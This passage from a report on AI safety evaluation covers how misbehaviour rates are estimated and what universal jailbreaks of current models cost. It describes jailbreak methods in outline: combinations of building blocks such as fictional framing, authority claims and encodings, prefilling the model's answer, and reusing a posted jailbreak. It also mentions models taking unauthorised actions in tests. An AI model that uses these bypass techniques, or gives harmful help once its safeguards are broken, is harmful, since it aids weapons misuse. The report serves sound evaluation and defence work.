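Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (July 2026) published a larger collection in *WeirdChat*, with more than 175,000 conversations showing over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. They used two searches, one that gradually adapts prompts with access to the model's internals and one that generates and tests prompts in bulk. Each conversation starts from a single user message. One model described a ritual of self-injury when asked for a meaningful ritual to seal a promise with a friend. Another replied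 in Russian to an English question about an ethical dilemma.

The searches also exposed gaps in the judge's instructions. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People therefore reviewed the conversations from the search, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge's verdicts matched theirs.

After the search, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses, while others appeared consistently. The new samples are essential because a search keeps prompts that happened to work. Suppose it tries 10,000 prompts once each, and each prompt has a 0.1% chance of eliciting the behaviour. About ten will succeed, and each of those will have a recorded success rate of 100%. Only resampling shows that they are no more likely to elicit the behaviour than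 the other prompts.

### Whether the test prompts resemble real use

Even a precise estimate is little help in predicting ordinary use if the test prompts differ from the ones people actually send. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source and differ only in number. They generated all their queries about a given substance with a single model, using one or two sets of instructions. Real attackers adapt to the deployed model's refusals, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

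A test can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it omits even a rare kind of message. Suppose one real message in 10,000 is of a kind the test omits, such as one from a very long conversation with someone in distress, and the model misbehaves in 1% of those. These cases alone amount to one in a million of all messages. If the test correctly estimated a rate of one in 100 million for all other messages, it would understate the total rate about a hundredfold. A larger test of the same kind would have the same error but a narrower confidence interval. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, avoids invented prompts but can't include uses that become popular only after release.

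Automated audits often report how frequently a behaviour appears in test scenarios, rather than in ordinary use. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates scenarios for a behaviour chosen by the researcher and measures how often and how severely the behaviour appears. The tool reliably separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones, so its figures are useful for comparing models. But because the scenarios are designed to test for the behaviour, we can't infer how often it occurs in real conversations from the fact that it appears in 20% of them.

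How often a behaviour occurs can also depend on details of the setting. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measures how 12 features of the test environment, six strategic and six not, affect how often models take unauthorised actions. Testers who measure such effects at least learn which differences between the test and real use would matter most.

Search makes the mismatch worse, because a prompt found by search is not a random draw from what users write. Jones and colleagues object that optimisation can find cases "too rare to ever come up in practice", or miss cases by searching the wrong kind of input. Using natural wording only partly addresses this objection, because a fluent, polite message that makes a model misbehave half the time may still resemble only one real message in 100 million. That would amount to one harmful response per 200 million messages.

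In principle, importance sampling can correct for this as well, by weighting each input by its probability in real use divided by the probability that the search would propose it. This requires knowing both probabilities. Yang and colleagues describe work by Wu and Hilton that does this for single-token outputs, using gradients and random search to propose inputs. The method works there because the researchers define the distribution of inputs themselves, but nobody has an exact formula for the probability that a user will write a particular message.

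*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for categories of queries instead of single prompts. The categories must be general enough to match messages real users send, but specific enough that the model reliably breaks its developer's rules. A developer can count how often a category occurs in real traffic, which is rarely possible for an exact prompt. If one message in 50,000 fits the category and the model misbehaves in 2% of a random sample of those messages, the category contributes 0.4 harmful responses per million messages overall.

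Outside researchers usually can't make this count because they don't have access to the traffic data. A developer can add up the contributions of several categories if they don't overlap. The total is only a lower limit on the rate in ordinary use, because it leaves out any category the search didn't find.

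## How much does it cost to break the safeguards of a current model?

Someone deliberately trying to get a model's help with a weapon has to get past its safeguards, which include refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Evaluators now report how much money, time and skill this takes, which matters more to such a person than how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

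A success rate alone can't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones if skilled attackers eventually break them all. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the success rate at 100% across the leading systems. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many harmful requests. Someone building a weapon needs answers to many questions, so one harmful sentence is of little use to them. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information.

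### Hours of expert work

Davies reported in a talk that breaking a model's safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies credits to engineering rather than greater intelligence. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies mentions work on GPT-5, so the figures probably date from 2025 or early 2026 and don't describe the latest models.

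The time an expert needs to break a model depends on their experience. Davies's team had spent two years on this work with most of the leading developers, so a beginner would probably need much longer, while someone who already knew a working method would need minutes. The measurement is also hard to repeat, because a team that has broken a model once knows how to do it again. Luck could explain a difference between 5 and 7 hours, but it can't easily explain one between 10 minutes and 7 hours.

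### Dollars of automated search

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures the effort in dollars. In June and July 2026 it tested models from four companies with attacks that a program assembled from known parts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, half of them plainly harmful and half asking for technical details that have hardly any legitimate use.

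The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as fictional settings, claims of authority and text encodings. These can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. To save money, the team tested them in three rounds. A combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then half of 24 new ones, and finally 75% of all 72. The first round rarely discards a good jailbreak, since one that works on 75% of requests passes it 97% of the time.

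| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the expert's experience could therefore expect to break Grok with the first or second combination, and would spend much less than $58. The random search probably better represents an attacker who has the toolkit but no sense of which combinations work.

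### Counting the cost of the first break

The $58 is the total spent on Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also model someone who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and tests it further only if it succeeds on at least half of them. Confirming that it is universal takes 103 requests in all, enough to limit false acceptances to 5% while recognising a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85% four times out of five. The expected cost is

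c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (1/w) × r,

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first screen, w is the share that pass both tests, and r is a correction for jailbreaks that resemble one another.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, 2% pass both tests and r is 1. On average, the attacker tries 50 combinations with 17.5 attempts each, which costs about $44. Without the screen, each combination would take 103 attempts and the total would be about $258. The next table gives the modelled costs for the two models that broke.

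| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The two ways of counting can give different answers about which domain is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, puts the average cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain at $24, the cheapest of all. But in the cost model, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains. This could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks only just passed or were variations on one idea, because the cost model gives less weight to both kinds.

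The correction for similar jailbreaks is questionable. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. But someone who draws combinations at random is as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones, because only the share of combinations that work matters. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten similar ones with one fix.

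The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. As the size of the first screen varied from 1 request to 30, the median modelled cost ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini, but Grok was cheaper every time. A real attacker also does not need to confirm a jailbreak on 103 requests before using it.

### What it means that a model held

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues report a cost above $14,200 in every domain. This is a lower bound based on the 3/N rule. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the true share of universal combinations is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. The search also found none for Grok and Gemini in biology, so the same bound applies to them, and it can't be used to rank these models by how hard they are to break.

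The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost of a successful attack, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, about 63% of attackers would succeed for less than the average cost, and 26% would succeed within their first 100 combinations.

The limit also applies only to random draws from this set of building blocks. An expert who charged $200 an hour and needed seven hours would cost $1,400, a tenth of the limit. The expert in FAR.AI's test found nothing on these two models either, but all 500 of those combinations were fixed in advance, so none of the attacks changed in response to the model's replies.

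Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, although they acknowledge that these can work especially well on the strongest models. Running an adaptive search for every combination and every request would have been too expensive. An attacker doesn't face that expense, because one successful search is enough. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard deliberately sets a minimum that any developer could meet with defences already in use elsewhere, rather than the hardest possible test. Failing it is therefore stronger evidence of weak safeguards than passing it is of strong ones.

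A model can also meet this standard and still give harmful answers, because a jailbreak that works on 70% of a domain's requests doesn't count. Prompts written for a single request don't count either, and Franco's tree search used such prompts to get harmful responses from Fable 5.1.

The judge's errors may have hidden some universal jailbreaks. In a check against 600 hand-labelled responses, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, or 33% in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every biology jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to pass. The share it misses must vary between jailbreaks, because ten of the expert's combinations did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier version. Even so, these missed successes may explain part of the apparent strength of Grok 4.5 and Gemini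 in biology.

Missed successes are less likely to explain the results for the strongest models. The hand-labelled responses included 200 drawn at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none of these was a real success according to the final labels. This evidence is indirect, because those two are older models from the same companies as the strongest ones.

The $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok that is universal in at least one domain. The launch post, which is less precise than the technical report, describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that works in every domain tested, but neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

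FAR.AI plans to add models as companies release them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since July, and the old results may not apply to them. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, compared with ten for Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

### Breaks that took minutes

Breaking the safeguards of some models takes almost no search. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, through the company's own service. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. A jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model then worked, unchanged, on 100% of the requests.

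Using an attack that somebody else had already developed took about 15 minutes. Two attacks that the team developed itself took 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The quickest attack did best because the work had already been done. The 15 minutes exclude the time spent on that work, so they are a fair estimate of the effort for the next attacker, but not of how hard the safeguards were to break originally.

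Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows a similar gap between direct requests and a simple attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the testers wrote the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text each time, compliance rose to as much as 99.4%. The method worked in every domain they tested.

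This is prefilling. The opening used on Kimi evidently worked much better than the standard one that Zhu, Amos and colleagues tested. Prefilling requires either a copy of the weights or a service that lets the user write part of the response. A company can remove the option from its own service, but not from copies that other people run.

Sometimes a model has no safeguard to break. A joint evaluation by the UK and US government institutes, published by NIST, found that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 allowed help with developing cyber exploits. A jailbreak success rate for that task would mean little, because the success rate is already high without one.

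### What the price leaves out

An attacker only has to find a universal jailbreak once, so the effort per harmful answer falls with every use. For example, to build FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes 15 minutes to break, to write most of the test requests. They then used it to produce ten sample answers to each of the 360 requests in the final set, or 3,600 answers in total.

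The dollar figures also leave out the risk of getting caught. On Grok, one random combination in 16 was universal in at least one domain, and the first round tests each combination on 40 requests across the five domains. An attacker would therefore send about 640 harmful requests before the first success, not counting the later rounds. If each request carried a 0.1% risk that the company would close the account, the attacker would lose the account before the first success about half the time. Searching through 333 combinations in a single domain would take about 2,700 requests, and the attacker would still have the account at the end only 7% of the time. On a well-monitored service, the number of suspicious requests may therefore deter attackers more than their price.

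The measured cost of breaking a closed model can be out of date within days, because the developer can change the filters around it. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publishing its results, so some of the jailbreaks it counted may have stopped working soon afterwards. But nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, as Struppek and colleagues point out, so the cost of breaking those copies can only fall.

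Breaking a model's safeguards cheaply is also more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable. In the institutes' evaluation, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Someone who can't break the strongest model has to use a weaker one. How much protection that gives depends on the task, since many harmful projects don't need the best model. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers they obtained were correct, so their prices are for answers that are detailed and relevant but may be wrong.

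Developers have started to look for a scale that combines several of these factors. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use. The proposal is based on CVSS, a scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. Such a grade would distinguish an easy jailbreak that yields nothing dangerous from a difficult one that gives access to harmful answers across a whole domain. However, it would rate only known jailbreaks, not how hard it would be to find another.

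Finding new attacks will probably cost less as AI takes over more of the search. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red practises against a group of defender models. It is rewarded when an attack succeeds, and the defenders are rewarded when they resist it, so each side has to keep improving. OpenAI focused it on prompt injection and used some of its largest training runs to build it. The team reports that GPT-Red discovered a class of attack they hadn't seen before. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses in models before release and doesn't let outsiders use it.

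With an attacker like GPT-Red, most of the cost is in training the attacker rather than searching for each attack, and a developer's success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts don't include that training cost. A model trained against the attacker may also resist it better than it resists others, so the developer needs a second, independent attacker to show that the improvement is general. OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6's result on FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't provide that check, because FAR.AI tested direct misuse, not prompt injection.
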